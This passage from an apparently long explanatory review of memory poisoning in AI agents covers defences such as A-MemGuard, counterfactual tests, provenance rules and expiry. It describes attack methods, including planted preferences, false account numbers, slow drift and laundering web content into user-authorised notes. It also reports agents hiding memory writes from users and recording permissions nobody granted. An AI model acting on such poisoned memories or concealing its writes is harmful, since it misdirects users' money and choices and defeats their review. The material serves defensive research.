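Suppose a doctor asks about patient A and the agent retrieves four past records. A-MemGuard has the model reason about the request four times, using a different record each time. Three of the records lead to A's file and one leads to B's. The software reduces each piece of reasoning to a chain of entities and relations, $\hat\rho_i$, and calculates how far each chain diverges from the whole set $\hat P$. Of the retrieved memories $M_r$, it keeps only those whose divergence score is no higher than a threshold $\tau$:

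$$M_{\text{val}} = \{\, m_i \in M_r : S_{\text{div}}(\hat\rho_i, \hat P) \le \tau \,\}$$

The software excludes the record that leads to B's file and saves the rejected reasoning as a "lesson" in a second memory. Before the agent acts, the software compares the agent's plan with these lessons, and the agent must revise any plan that resembles one.

Wei and colleagues report cutting attack success by over 95 per cent. This figure matches the first stage of their test on a hospital-records agent, retrieval, where the success rate fell from 100 per cent to about 2 per cent or less. The full attack still succeeded in 6 to 36 per cent of cases, down from 100. The reduction was smaller on a question-answering agent, and in one set-up success fell only from 48.1 to 42.9 per cent. The success rate of MINJA fell from about 66 per cent to about 25.

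The paper describes the harm to ordinary work as minimal, but the effect varied. The hospital agent's accuracy on normal questions fell from 83.0 to 71.3 per cent with one pairing of model and retriever, and rose slightly with another. All the tests used GPT-4o-mini or an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, both of which are now old.

The method relies on most of the retrieved memories being unpoisoned. When Wei and colleagues increased the number of memories retrieved from two to eight, end-to-end attack success on the hospital agent fell from 42 to 4 per cent, because the unpoisoned majority became easier to identify. In Sunil and colleagues' tests, which did not compare memories in this way, attacks succeeded more often when more entries were loaded. Retrieving more memories is therefore safer only if the software compares them and most are unpoisoned.

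An attacker can try to make forged entries the majority in the memory store. *Your Agent's Memories Are Not Its Own* (2026) reports that A-MemGuard works against attacks that plant a few entries but fails when an attacker floods the store with consistent forgeries. The attacker may not have to plant every copy, because agents can write more copies themselves, as they did in MemoryDojo. Deshmukh and Das, in *MemShield*, propose checking the entries' metadata (information about the entries rather than their content), arguing that coordinated attacks leave signs there that content checks miss.

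For a personal assistant, the more common problem may be that there is nothing to compare. Most people have at most one stored entry about their preferred travel company. *MemForm* (2026) adapted A-MemGuard for its own tests and had to skip the comparison whenever only one record was available. Torres and colleagues add that the method doesn't suit factual memories, because they don't provide lines of reasoning to compare. A-MemGuard therefore suits agents that store many worked examples of similar tasks much better than it suits assistants that remember personal details.

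### Testing a memory before the agent acts

The last opportunity comes when the agent has chosen an action but not yet carried it out. Software can then ask whether the agent would have chosen the same action without a particular memory. If $r$ is the agent's response with all its retrieved memories and $r_{-i}$ is its response without memory $i$, Gao, Xia and colleagues define the influence of that memory as

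$$\Delta_i = d(r, r_{-i})$$

where $d$ measures the difference between the two responses. They used this to analyse attacks after the event. When they removed a single harmful entry, 95.7 per cent of the poisoned answers became clean. For attacks spread over several entries, removing the whole group did the same for 88.9 per cent. But they knew which entries they had planted, and a working defence would have to find them.

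*DriftGuard* (2026) applies a similar test to agents that use tools. To label a memory's effect, its developers restore the agent to a saved point and run it twice from there, once with the memory intact and once with the suspicious part neutralised. The files, tools and random seed stay the same, so a different action should be due to the memory. They repeat the pair of runs three times and take a majority vote, counting ties as no effect. *AttriGuard* (2026) applies the same reasoning to text in tool results, to check whether a tool call depends on steering by that text.

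Suppose an agent is about to pay an invoice to an unfamiliar account. If the account number changes when the software neutralises one memory, that memory determined where the money would go. This test is much narrower than judging whether the memory looks suspicious, and polite wording doesn't help an attacker get past it.

A memory that influences the agent isn't necessarily poisoned, because a user's real preferences should also change what the agent does. The test identifies the memory that somebody needs to verify before the payment, but the software still needs another source to determine whether that memory is true.

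Copies can also defeat a test that removes one memory at a time. If two entries give the same false account number, the agent will use it whichever entry the software removes, so neither will appear to have any influence. The software would have to recognise that the entries are related and remove them together. The test can also take many runs. Checking ten loaded memories with three pairs of runs each could take up to sixty runs before a single tool call, so this kind of check makes most sense for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders.

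A check that takes less computation looks only at the order of the agent's tool calls. Leong (2026), in *Forensic Trajectory Signatures for Agent Memory Poisoning Detection*, studied poisoned agents that leak information by e-mail. If such an agent has to look up the destination with a memory tool, the lookup must come before the e-mail in any successful attack. The method needs a visible lookup, so it doesn't cover assistants that load memories straight into the prompt.

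### Why checking single steps misses slow change

Some attacks have no step that looks alarming by itself. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that planting a poisoned memory looks like a normal write and using it looks like a normal read. No single session contains evidence of both the write and the read.

A University of Calgary study simulated 2,614 multi-step attacks on agents with memory, according to an account in Homeland Security News Wire by one of the researchers, who worked with Hadis Karimipour. The attacks were of four types: chain poisoning, policy rewriting, backdoor triggering and slow drift. The researchers followed the agent's behaviour throughout each attack instead of recording only whether it succeeded. Some attacks were hard to distinguish from normal behaviour for much of the interaction. Slow drift and backdoor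 triggers in particular could pass checks on individual steps until their effects appeared.

The account gives no detection rates, so it doesn't show how often step-by-step checks fail. They can fail when an attacker makes a series of small changes. Suppose an agent may approve expenses of up to 100 euros, and a check flags any change of more than 20 per cent to that limit. An attacker who gets the agent to raise the limit ten times, by 10 per cent each time, will bring it to about 259 euros without triggering the check. Comparing the current limit with the original would reveal the change.

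The software therefore needs a fixed starting point and a history of changes. It also needs a way to recognise legitimate change, because people's preferences and companies' rules shift gradually. Comparing an agent with its starting point can show how much it has changed, but the user or the company has to decide whether the change is legitimate.

### What the checks cost when nobody is attacking

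Nearly everything an assistant reads is harmless, so a check spends most of its time on honest content. Bhowmik measured the cost of four simple defences in the absence of any attack. The test used five long conversations from LoCoMo, a benchmark for conversational memory, with 255 questions in all. Each condition ran three times on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite with Mem0 as the memory system:

| Defence | When it runs | Extra tokens (%) | What it removed |
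|---|---|---:|---|
| Search for known attack phrases | Write time | 0 | Nothing |
| Check of where text came from | Write time | 0 | Nothing |
| Model looks for suspicious messages | Write time | 1.5 | 9 of 2,250 messages |
| Model filters retrieved memories | Read time | 3.0 | 169 of 7,650 memories judged |
| All four together | Both | 4.5 | 9 messages and 101 memories |

No defence produced a detectable loss of accuracy. The margins of error ranged from 2.4 to 4.6 percentage points, so a loss of one or two points could have gone unnoticed. The conversations don't record where text came from, so the check on origin had no data to use, and its result doesn't show how it would behave in practice.

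The read-time filter made many more mistakes than its effect on accuracy suggests. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9 per cent of questions. An annotator reviewed 50 of the dropped memories, and Bhowmik decided four uncertain cases. They judged that the content justified only 2 of the 50 drops. Of the other 48, 26 removed something relevant to the question. In only 3 of those 26 cases, the agent answered incorrectly with the filter but correctly without it. Such errors were too rare to show up in average accuracy, though frequent enough to matter to a user.

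Bhowmik's study included no attacks, so it did not measure how much protection these defences give, and it tested no check at act time. The results also don't show that read-time filters are bad in general, because this one judged each memory without the user's question or the message the memory came from, and its prompt warned that some memories might be planted. The filter could also repeat a wrong decision whenever the system retrieved the same memory, and it rejected each memory it dropped 2.4 times on average. Bhowmik suggests giving the filter both the question and the original message. That would use more tokens and require the memory system to keep a link from every entry to its source.

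## Do records of origin and human approval make review reliable?

A filter that reads only the text of a memory has to judge whether it looks true. If the memory system also records where each entry came from, developers can instead test whether the source was entitled to make the claim. A stranger's blog post, for example, is not a valid source for which travel company a user prefers, however convincing its wording.

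### What a record of origin holds

Ding and colleagues distinguish an entry's provenance from its authority. Provenance covers the entry's source, its time, and any changes on the way into memory. Authority is the entry's permission to influence an action. A record supplies the provenance, but developers still need a rule for deciding from it whether the entry may influence an action.

For the false preference in the Madeira example, a useful record might look like this:

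| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Source | A blog post, read as a web page |
| Time | March, while summarising the post |
| Author of the entry | The assistant's memory writer |
| Parent entries | None |
| Confirmed by the user | No |

An assistant's memory might contain an entry stating that the user likes to book with Larkmoor Travel, even though she never said so. A reviewer can discover this only from the record of where the entry came from. The software has to fill in that record, because a model doing so can get the source wrong or be misled by the attacker's account of it.

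### Capping trust at the level of the source

Singh (2026), in *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?*, tests a simple rule on a memory system called Nous. For each attribute, such as a person's employer, Nous stores a probability for every possible value. A new claim shifts those probabilities, and the size and direction of the shift depend on the claim's reliability, $r$:

$$r = \min(\text{origin score}, \text{content score})$$

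A model sets the content score from the wording, so a firm statement scores high and a hesitant one scores low. The origin score depends on the channel, such as the user's own messages or the web. Confident wording cannot raise a claim's score above its origin score.

Suppose the blog post states flatly that the user always books with Larkmoor. The claim scores 0.95 for content and 0.2 for origin, and its reliability is the lower score, 0.2. Averaging the two would give 0.575, which the attacker could easily raise by wording the claim more confidently. False claims that Singh phrased authoritatively got an average content score of 0.96, against 0.25 for hedged ones.

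In the main experiment, four trusted observations established a fact, and a simulated attacker then added false ones through a channel with an origin score of 0.2. Each cell shows how often the false value won, in per cent, over 400 trials:

| How the memory decides | 1 false claim | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Newest claim wins | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Most frequent claim wins | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
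| Reliability from wording only | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Reliability capped by origin | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The formula for updating explains why fifty claims did no better than one. With two possible values, a claim with score $r$ multiplies the odds of the value it supports by $r/(1-r)$. When $r$ is 0.2, the odds are multiplied by a quarter, so each repetition makes the false value less likely. At 0.5 a claim has no effect, and above that an attacker can make the false value win by repeating it. The defence did hold up to 0.5, however many claims were made, and failed above about 0.55, so the averaged score of 0.575 would have been too high.

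The cut-off should be lower when there are more candidate values. For $n$ possible values, the formula as written gives a cut-off of $1/n$. With six values that is about 0.17, so each repetition through a channel scored at 0.2 would strengthen the repeated value. Singh's reported cut-off fits the case of two competing values, and a store with many competing values would need its own test.

By the same arithmetic, a true claim from a low-scored channel also counts as evidence against itself. This probably explains why accuracy fell when Singh sent genuine corrections through a channel scored at 0.3. It dropped from 100 to 54 per cent on average, and to 21 per cent in the noisiest test. An assistant with this rule could therefore keep an old flight time because the airline's correction arrived by e-mail.

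All of these tests used artificial data, and Singh assigned the channel scores by hand. Attack success returned to 100 per cent when a trusted tool passed on a false claim it had picked up from the attacker, because the claim then got the tool's high score. Attack success fell back to zero in a test where the claim kept its original low score, but Nous has no mechanism for preserving that score.

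### How an entry loses its origin

*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (Louck, 2026) describes three ways the origin of an untrusted claim can become hidden. The agent may summarise a web page and save the summary as its own note. A trusted tool may repeat text that an attacker put into it, as when a company's support system returns a message written by a customer. Or an attacker may plant the same claim in several places, so that the copies seem to confirm one another.

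Summaries easily lose the origin of their material. In *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked six small open-weight models to write useful memories from material that included hostile outside content. On tasks adapted from AgentDojo, a test suite for prompt injection, the models presented that content as the user's history, an established workflow or something like a confirmation in 95.8 to 100 per cent of the malicious cases. The prompt did not ask them to keep track of sources, and larger current models might do better. But this is a natural error for a program designed to write short notes about its user.

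Memory records can also misstate what a user said or approved when there is no attacker. Lin and colleagues cite experiments by Mao and colleagues in which an assistant's notes sometimes stated a claim more confidently than the user had. Editing those notes made the agents rely on them less. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) reports that other researchers found memory writers recording permissions that nobody had granted, even in ordinary use.

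Xu, Xiao and colleagues therefore keep the origin outside the text, where the model can't rewrite it. If observations $o_1, \dots, o_n$ support a claim $q$, the claim gets no more authority than the least trusted of them:

$$\text{auth}(q) \le \min_i \, \text{auth}(o_i)$$

The rule applies to each claim separately, so a summary can include the user's choice of hotel and a phone number from a website without giving them equal authority. Only an event that the platform itself records, such as a click on a confirmation button, can raise a claim's authority, so the words "user-confirmed" inside a memory have no effect.

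A second rule requires stronger authority for riskier actions. Outside content is enough to authorise looking something up, but a purchase, message or password change needs a recorded confirmation. With memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, an agent without defences carried out the unauthorised action in 93.3 per cent of synthetic cases. A content filter lowered this to 20.0 per cent, but it also blocked half of the legitimate actions and stopped none of the extra attacks in a harder set. With both rules in place, no unauthorised high-risk action went through. This result follows from the design as long as the labels are correct, so the experiment provides little evidence of how often real software would label something wrongly.

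### What signed records prove

In *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026), the writer of each entry signs it with a private key, and the system lists it in a log that nobody can alter without detection. The signature proves who wrote the entry and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't prove that the entry is true or show what the writer had been reading, so an agent's summary of a hostile page also carries a valid signature.

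For this reason MemLineage also links each entry to its parents, the earlier entries that were in the context when the agent wrote it. Every link has a weight $w$ between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the new entry. Trust levels run from 0 (trusted) to 3 (external), and a new entry takes the worst level among the parents whose weight exceeds a threshold $\tau$:

$$\text{trust}(c) = \max_{p} \; \mathbf{1}[w(p,c) > \tau] \cdot \text{trust}(p)$$

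Ouyang and Hou prove that an entry stays untrusted through any number of rewrites if every link back to an untrusted source is above the threshold. Software can then refuse a sensitive action that depends on that entry.

The condition about links is hard to meet. Suppose a model estimates the weights, giving the first link 0.9 and each later link 0.7 times the weight of the one before. The fifth link then has a weight of $0.9 \times 0.7^4 \approx 0.22$. With a threshold of 0.3, that link doesn't count, so the fifth summary has no strong parent, and MemLineage treats such an entry as trusted. Poisoned content can therefore become trusted after enough summaries, or immediately if the agent saves an entry without declaring its parent.

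Developers can close these gaps, but the fixes also affect legitimate entries. They can give every entry the agent had retrieved a full weight of 1 so that the warning never fades, but then legitimate notes written near an untrusted document inherit the warning too. They can also block sensitive actions based on entries with no recorded parent, but this blocks actions based on instructions the user saved directly, since those have no parent either.

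The perfect scores in the paper's main comparison come from scripted tests of the mechanism. Ouyang and Hou also ran a few trials with live models, in which a poisoned document became a memory in one session and could trigger an e-mail in the next. GPT-5.3-Codex sent the e-mail in 5 of 20 trials without a defence and in none with MemLineage. Twenty trials are too few to rule out a failure rate of 10 or 15 per cent for MemLineage.

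In ordinary work, agents often have trusted and untrusted material in context together, such as a real bill and a stranger's note. A rule that blocked every sensitive action whenever anything untrusted was present stopped all 13 tasks of this kind. Another method checked where each value came from and replaced a bad one when a trusted source supplied the right one. It completed 9 of the 13 tasks and still blocked every value from the attacker.

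### Tying permission to act to the source

In Louck's design, the software fixes an entry's authority when it saves the entry, instead of relying on estimated links. Content from outside can't justify any consequential action, the agent's own notes can inform an answer, and values from the user or a trusted tool can justify an action. The software treats anything derived from untrusted content as untrusted, including a trusted tool's output if untrusted content went into it.

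Suppose an e-mail gives a new bank account for a supplier, and the agent remembers it. However many copies of the e-mail arrive, the agent can't pay an invoice into that account until either the user approves the payment or two independent trusted sources, such as the company's supplier register and the bank, confirm the number.

Louck proved by computer that this rule prevents unauthorised actions in all 3,270 reachable states of a small model with three memory slots and two sessions. A further argument, partly done by hand, extends the result to larger memories. The proof also shows that, within the model, any defence that relies on content or on alterable derivation links can fail.

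The experiments used eight models from six companies, none of them current. The table gives the share of attacks that led to the harmful action, first when the attack was direct and then when it disguised its origin in one of the three ways above:

| Defence | Direct (%) | Origin disguised (%) | Corroborated legitimate actions allowed (%) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Scoring the content | 0 | 68 | 100 |
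| Derivation links | 0 | 47 | 100 |
| Tracking trust within one session only | 84 | 68 | 100 |
| Authority fixed by origin | 0 | 0 | 100 |

The row for derivation links covers Louck's own version of a system like MemLineage, and this version trusts entries whose history is unclear. On three models, a stricter version stopped every attack that used a summary but let through 74 per cent of attacks that used a trusted tool. It also blocked legitimate actions with an unclear history. MemLineage's option of counting every retrieved entry as a full parent is close to Louck's inheritance rule, so the two designs are more similar than the table suggests.

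The origin rule also worked outside the scenarios Louck had designed for it, blocking all 1,152 attempts with four published attacks. Those attacks succeeded 38.2 per cent of the time on undefended agents. One of the four attacks was Trojan Hippo, the dormant e-mail attack described earlier. Derivation links gave no protection against it because the attacker's address did not conflict with anything in the trusted records.

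Records of origin help only if the software labels the source correctly. Louck assumes that it can do this from the channel by which text arrives. The "Summarize with AI" links that Microsoft found break that assumption, because they put a company's text in the user's own input field. Unless the assistant marked text that a link had filled in, it would give an advertiser the user's authority. In a shared memory store, the label also has to identify the individual user, because the MINJA attacker is a real user too.

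Trusted sources can also be compromised. In Louck's simulation, attacks never succeeded when the attacker controlled one trusted source, but succeeded 67 per cent of the time when the attacker controlled two independent sources. Requiring a third confirmation reduced that rate to zero. Two sources that draw on the same database should count as one.

Timing also matters, even for words that really came from the user. When an agent compresses a long conversation, it may repeat an old approval, change the order of messages or drop one. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* argues that a label of origin alone would not catch these errors, and proposes checking each action against the complete sequence of the user's messages.

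The largest gap in Louck's rule is that it governs actions but not answers. An assistant that followed it could still recommend Larkmoor Travel, ideally with a note that the preference came from a blog post, but could not book a trip based on that memory without confirmation. The rule gives strong protection against a planted account number, but much less against companies that only want a favourable mention.

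### Scoring the agents that write

Another approach gives each agent that writes to memory a trust score. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a system that runs on the user's own computer and serves several agents. It stores each memory with the name of the agent that created it, the protocol the agent used, the agent's trust score at the time, and a history of changes. An agent's score rises when it writes consistently and falls after contradictions, flagged content or sudden bursts of activity. An agent whose score is below 0.3 can no longer write or delete memories.

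In simulations, honest agents ended with a score of about 0.95 and a malicious one with 0.05. An agent that behaved well for 100 operations and then began injecting false content fell from 0.90 to 0.25. Most memory poisoning needs only one bad operation, but if every bad operation counted equally, this agent's score would have fallen below 0.3, the threshold for blocking it, only after about 77.

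The score also applies to the wrong party in many of the attacks in the earlier sections. When a web page plants a preference, the user's own assistant, which has an excellent record of behaviour, writes the entry. Such scores are better suited to finding a faulty or hijacked agent among several, and the stored names then help to identify everything it wrote. Louck cites Bhardwaj's SuperLocalMemory as an example of content scoring, but it scores behaviour, so the 68 per cent in the table above doesn't test it directly.

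### Memories that users never see

Software can establish that a claim came from a web page, but only the user can say whether she agrees with it. She is therefore the best reviewer of her own preferences, provided she knows that an entry exists.

Users often won't notice when an assistant writes to its memory. According to *Agents of Chaos* (2026), OpenClaw silently prompts the agent to write lasting notes shortly before it compresses a long conversation, and it does this by default. The purpose is harmless, but this step makes unannounced writes normal, so the lack of an announcement isn't a warning sign.

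In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) counted an e-mail attack as successful only if the agent stored the false memory, gave no hint of it in its reply, and later behaved differently because of it. With GPT-5.4 in OpenClaw, 75.0 per cent of attacks succeeded when a user asked the agent to check the inbox, and 1.8 per cent succeeded when the request also told the agent to report what it had checked and done.

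Most of that drop came from disclosure. The false memory still reached the store in 67.9 per cent of cases, down from 94.6 per cent, so somebody would still have had to read the report, understand it and delete the entry. The request worked less well on an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.5, where 19.6 per cent of attacks stayed hidden and succeeded. One older model, MiniMax-M2.5, often exposed the attack by accident because it included its reasoning in the reply. Zhang and colleagues point out that attacks are easier to hide when agents show less of their work.

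An attacker's text can influence what a model says about its own actions, so the model's account is a weak way to notify users of changes to memory. A message that the software displays after every memory write is safer, like the notices that ChatGPT and Gemini showed in Rehberger's demonstrations. Copilot's log of memory updates is mainly for security staff.

How much a user can review also depends on the memory's form. A saved fact is one line that she can read and delete. When a background process composes memory from whole conversations, as OpenAI's does, a false belief may not exist as a separate line. Claude Code's instruction files and OpenClaw's memories are readable text, but users have to open them. Zhang and colleagues note that many databases behind other agents aren't designed for people to read. Background work makes inspection harder still, because the agent may check e-mail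 on a schedule while its owner is asleep.

### Asking a person to approve

An assistant can ask for approval before it stores a memory or before it acts on one. Before a memory is stored, the user can easily reject one that names the wrong favourite brand. She is less able to judge a supplier's account number or a technical rule about her company's software, and she may not know why either will matter. Before a payment, the consequence is clear, but the request has to show the right details. If it reads only "Pay this invoice?", she may well approve it even if a poisoned memory has changed the account.

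Louck's design ties approval to the exact action. The user's authorisation covers one tool, one value such as the account number, and one amount, and it carries a time and a single-use code. If the account changes after she approves the payment, the authorisation no longer matches and the software blocks the payment. The same approval also can't authorise a second payment, because the code has already been used.

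In Rehberger's attack on Gemini, the user did say "yes", but in answer to a different question. A design that accepts approval only for an entry or value displayed to the user would have prevented that mistake.

Showing users the correct details would not help if they read them and still approve a memory they should reject. Xu, Xiao and colleagues exclude attackers who trick someone into confirming, and Louck assumes that the attacker doesn't control the user's approval. Zhang and colleagues simulated a vigilant user by adding a sentence to the prompt and had no human participants, so their experiments don't measure how often real people would notice a false memory or how quickly they would start approving memories without reading them.

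There is good reason to worry about human approval. Someone whose assistant asks about ten new memories a day would answer 3,650 requests a year, and perhaps one of them would concern a planted entry. Asking only when a sensitive action depends on an untrusted value would greatly reduce the number of requests. Louck's rule does this, and requires no further approval for a value that the user supplied or that two trusted sources confirm. Raising the required number of sources to three or four makes more payments wait for a person. Louck leaves open how often two independent sources exist for everyday tasks, so these results don't yet show how many requests a typical user would face.

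The record of origin can make each remaining request easier to answer. An accountant who sees only "Pay 2,400 euros to this account?" has little basis for a decision. If the screen also shows that the account number came from an e-mail in March and differs from the one in the supplier register, she knows what to check and can telephone the supplier before approving the payment.

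## Do expiry and deletion remove the poison?

If the supplier tells the accountant that the new account number is false, she can refuse the payment, but the entry stays in the assistant's memory until the software removes it after a while or someone deletes it. Expiry works even on entries that nobody has noticed, but it removes true entries as quickly as false ones.

### Four ways to let memories lapse

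With a fixed lifetime, the software removes every entry a set time after writing it. For example, developers can keep session summaries in Amazon Bedrock for up to a year, and Velida suggested deleting his health assistant's old conversations after 90 days. Decay gradually lowers an entry's trust score or search rank as the entry ages, until the software stops loading it.

Eviction removes entries only when the store is full, usually starting with the oldest or least used. The sliding window in the *Zombie Agents* tests worked this way. How long a poisoned entry lasts depends on how much else the assistant stores, so in a lightly used assistant it may stay for years.

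With renewal of consent, the assistant periodically asks the user whether to keep an entry, and removes it if she says no or doesn't answer. This is a form of scheduled review, and it takes up the user's attention. Someone with 300 stored entries would face about three questions a day if each entry needed renewal every 90 days, and fewer than one a day with yearly renewal.

All of these rules limit how long an attack lasts more than whether it works at all. The invented entry described earlier has a 54 per cent chance of taking effect in each related session. If the user has one such session a week, the entry takes effect about 28 times in a year. With a lifetime of 30 days, it gets about four chances and takes effect about twice, but the chance that it works at least once is still about 96 per cent if the sessions are independent. Expiry therefore helps much more against a planted preference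 that slants recommendations for months than against a false account number, which needs to work only once.

### How decay treats confident lies and cautious truths

A common form of decay halves an entry's trust at regular intervals. If $T_0$ is the trust score when the system stores the entry, $t$ is the entry's age and $h$ is the half-life, the score at age $t$ is

$$T(t) = T_0 \times 2^{-t/h}$$

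The software ignores the entry once $T(t)$ falls below a threshold $\theta$, which happens after $h \log_2(T_0/\theta)$.

Suppose an entry's score halves every 30 days and the entry is deleted when its score falls below 0.5. A poisoned entry that starts at 1.0 lasts 30 days, while a legitimate entry that starts at 0.6, perhaps because the user sounded unsure, lasts about 8 days (30 × log₂ 1.2 ≈ 7.9). A high score for a poisoned entry is realistic, since the guard model in one of the hospital-records tests gave its maximum score to 54 malicious records.

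Many systems also treat an entry as fresh each time the assistant uses it. If every use resets $t$ to zero, a poisoned entry that the assistant retrieves every three weeks never expires, because its score falls only to about 0.62 before the next reset. The assistant would have to use the honest entry at least every 7 days to keep it from expiring.

Basing the starting score on where the claim came from, as in Singh's rule, would fix the first problem. A claim from a stranger's web page might start at 0.2 and never reach the threshold. But then the check on origin would be keeping the poison out, and decay would add nothing.

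### Why frequent use is a poor sign of honesty

The idea of resetting the clock comes from systems that researchers built to make memory useful, with no attacker in mind. MemoryBank, which Zhong and colleagues presented in 2024, borrowed the forgetting curve of the nineteenth-century psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus. It models a memory's retention as $R = e^{-t/S}$, where $t$ is the time since the last recall and $S$ is the memory's strength. Strength starts at 1, and each recall adds 1 to it and resets $t$ to zero.

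With time measured in days, a new memory's retention falls to 37 per cent after one day. A day after its first recall, retention is 61 per cent, and a day after its ninth, it is 90 per cent. A memory fades more slowly each time it is recalled. This makes sense for an assistant that should remember its user's job and forget a passing remark about the weather.

An attacker can exploit the same rule by wording an entry to match common requests, so that it is recalled more often than most legitimate entries. Lin and colleagues warn that keeping entries because they are recent or often used may preserve malicious ones while discarding legitimate ones. In tests by Pulipaka and colleagues, similarity search returned planted notes about how an agent should work for nearly every request, including unrelated ones. If each retrieval had reset the clock, hardly any of those notes would ever have expired.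 Yet the rule could delete a note about a user's penicillin allergy, which may come up only once in two years.

Developers can avoid part of this problem by resetting an entry's expiry timer only when the user confirms the entry, not whenever a search returns it. An attacker can use wording to influence what searches return but can't easily get the user to confirm an entry.

Expiry also depends on what the memory writer keeps. *MemSecBench* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes an attacker's PDF for setting up a new supplier, with payment instructions that are valid only until 30 June. The assistant reads the file on 30 May and saves the payment details without the end date. On 13 July it uses them to send an invoice payment to an obsolete account. Storing the end date in a separate field, as Graphiti does with its validity periods, could have prevented this.

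### Has anyone tested expiry against poisoning?

In January 2026 Sunil and colleagues proposed that a poisoned memory would recover on its own if the trust assigned to each record fell as the record aged. When their hospital-records agent chose examples, it was meant to leave out records below a trust threshold and rank the rest by trust and similarity to the request. A cleanup process would delete old records with low trust. The researchers expected attacks to succeed less and less often as ordinary requests continued.

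Neither of the two runs tested whether expiry removes the poison. One stored nothing that could decay, and the other gave full trust to every record it stored. Waiting longer would not have removed the malicious records from the second memory while keeping the honest ones, because both kinds started with equal scores at about the same time and would have crossed the threshold together.

As of early December 2026, no published experiment seems to have measured how plain age-based expiry of a poisoned memory affects attacks. Gao and colleagues list temporal decay among possible extensions of MemPoison, their benchmark of attacks spread over several entries.

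Two studies measured how poison fares as new material accumulates after the attack, which is different from testing a rule that removes old entries. In *When Malicious Instructions Persist* (2026), agents worked through up to five harmless tasks between the attack and the request that triggered it. The attack's success rate fell in some cases, but there was no general decline. *Do Agents Dream of False Memories?* (2026) examines planted memories in two systems running on GPT-4o-mini, an older model. One of them, NGMemory, links all sessions in a graph, and its retrieval rate for the planted entry stayed at or near 100 per cent however long the gap.

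In the other, UniversalRAG, success rose from 45 to 50 and then 75 per cent as the gap grew in one set-up. In a second set-up, it fell from 65 to 45 per cent and then rose to 75. The researchers suggest that after later conversation on other subjects, fewer recent entries competed with the planted one. They conclude that defenders can't rely on the ageing of sessions and should filter entries before storing them. The results support the first conclusion for systems that leave old entries in place, but they don't measure what a strict 30-day limit would do.

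*Weighted Memory Tree* (2026) comes closer to testing managed forgetting. The system weights its entries, and a controller folds some away and suppresses others. The test store held 1,118 entries, 409 of them poisoned. Without the controller, all the poisoned entries stayed active. With the full system, almost none persisted, yet attacks still succeeded 41.9 per cent of the time. This may be because poisoned entries can affect the assistant before the controller suppresses them, as in the 30-day example above. The comparison switched off weighting and suppression together, so it doesn't isolate the effect of an entry's age.

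### Decay that follows suspicion instead of age

Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, present a defence called DREAM, in which entries fade according to how suspicious they look. Each entry $i$ has a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 that multiplies its similarity score in searches. At every maintenance cycle $t$, the weight of an entry that fails DREAM's checks shrinks as follows:

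$$w_i(t+1) = w_i(t)\,e^{-\lambda_i(t)} \qquad \lambda_i(t) = \lambda_0\,\big(1 + k\,s_i(t)\big)\big(1 - c_i(t)\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a suspicion score and $c_i$ measures how useful the entry has been, both from 0 to 1. The settings $\lambda_0 = 0.4$ and $k = 10$ gave the best accuracy in one test. With these settings, an entry with no record of usefulness keeps 67 per cent of its weight each cycle if it isn't suspicious and about 1 per cent if it is fully suspicious. Stable entries that have proved useful regain weight.

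DREAM measures how suspicious each entry is by adding slight random noise to its embedding, then comparing the result with the original embedding and with the average of the whole store. It uses this method because earlier research suggested that poisoned entries react unusually to such noise.

On a hospital-records agent running on GPT-5.4-mini, DREAM cut the success rate of MINJA, the attack through ordinary queries, from 90.71 to 1.60 per cent. Accuracy on normal questions rose from 69.52 to 77.01 per cent. On an agent that answers general-knowledge questions, MINJA's success rate fell from 90.80 to 12.00 per cent. Much of the benefit seems to come from making suspicious memories decay faster. In tests with a different attack, setting $k$ to zero, which removes this effect, lowered the hospital agent's accuracy from 85.03 to 65.78 per cent.

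These are good results against two known attacks, but they may not carry over to personal assistants. The noise test finds unusual embeddings, not false statements, and a planted preference in everyday language may have an ordinary embedding. The usefulness score could also protect some poison. With the settings above, a fully suspicious entry with a usefulness score of 0.9 keeps about 64 per cent of its weight each cycle. Wang and colleagues found that agents often followed a planted rule and still completed the user's task, so such a rule might well earn a high usefulness score.

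### Why deleting the visible entry may fail

Suppose the user in the Madeira example finds the line about Larkmoor Travel in her list of memories and deletes it. By then the assistant may have summarised the Lisbon conversation, including her supposed preference, and used that summary to update her profile. It may also have cached an answer that recommends Larkmoor. Lin and colleagues say traces of a deleted memory can also remain in conversation logs, search indexes, shared stores and audit records.

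In *Forget the Lineage*, Ameur, Mokhtari and Bouzefrane (2026) planted 71 secrets, such as a new door code, in ten long conversations and had Qwen2.5-7B write the memory. In 60 cases, the exact secret ended up in at least one derived memory, where it would have stayed readable after the user's original message was deleted. The secrets were true, but a model could copy a false preference in the same way.

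They also ran Mem0 on six messages, from which it wrote 11 memories. They searched for the sensitive subjects and removed all three matches with Mem0's own delete function. No remaining memory mentioned the secrets, yet all three secrets were still in the files on disk, partly because Mem0's history database keeps the text of deleted memories by design. This is a failed deletion for privacy, but it is less serious for poisoning because text in a history file can't influence the assistant unless something loads it again, for example when an administrator restores a backup.

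Derived entries that the assistant can still retrieve are the greater danger. Yang and colleagues found in MemoryDojo that sessions often load poison from entries written after the attack, and deleting the original entry leaves the later ones in place.

Lin and colleagues cite similar evidence from agents that build new skills out of old ones. Removing the harmful source skills recovered little of the lost performance. Also removing every skill derived from them, with perfect knowledge of which those were, recovered more but not all of it.

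Poison can also return after a thorough cleaning of memory. An open session may still hold it in a summary, plan or cached working state and write it back to memory. The web page or shared file it came from may also still exist, and the assistant could read it again.

### Restoring an earlier snapshot

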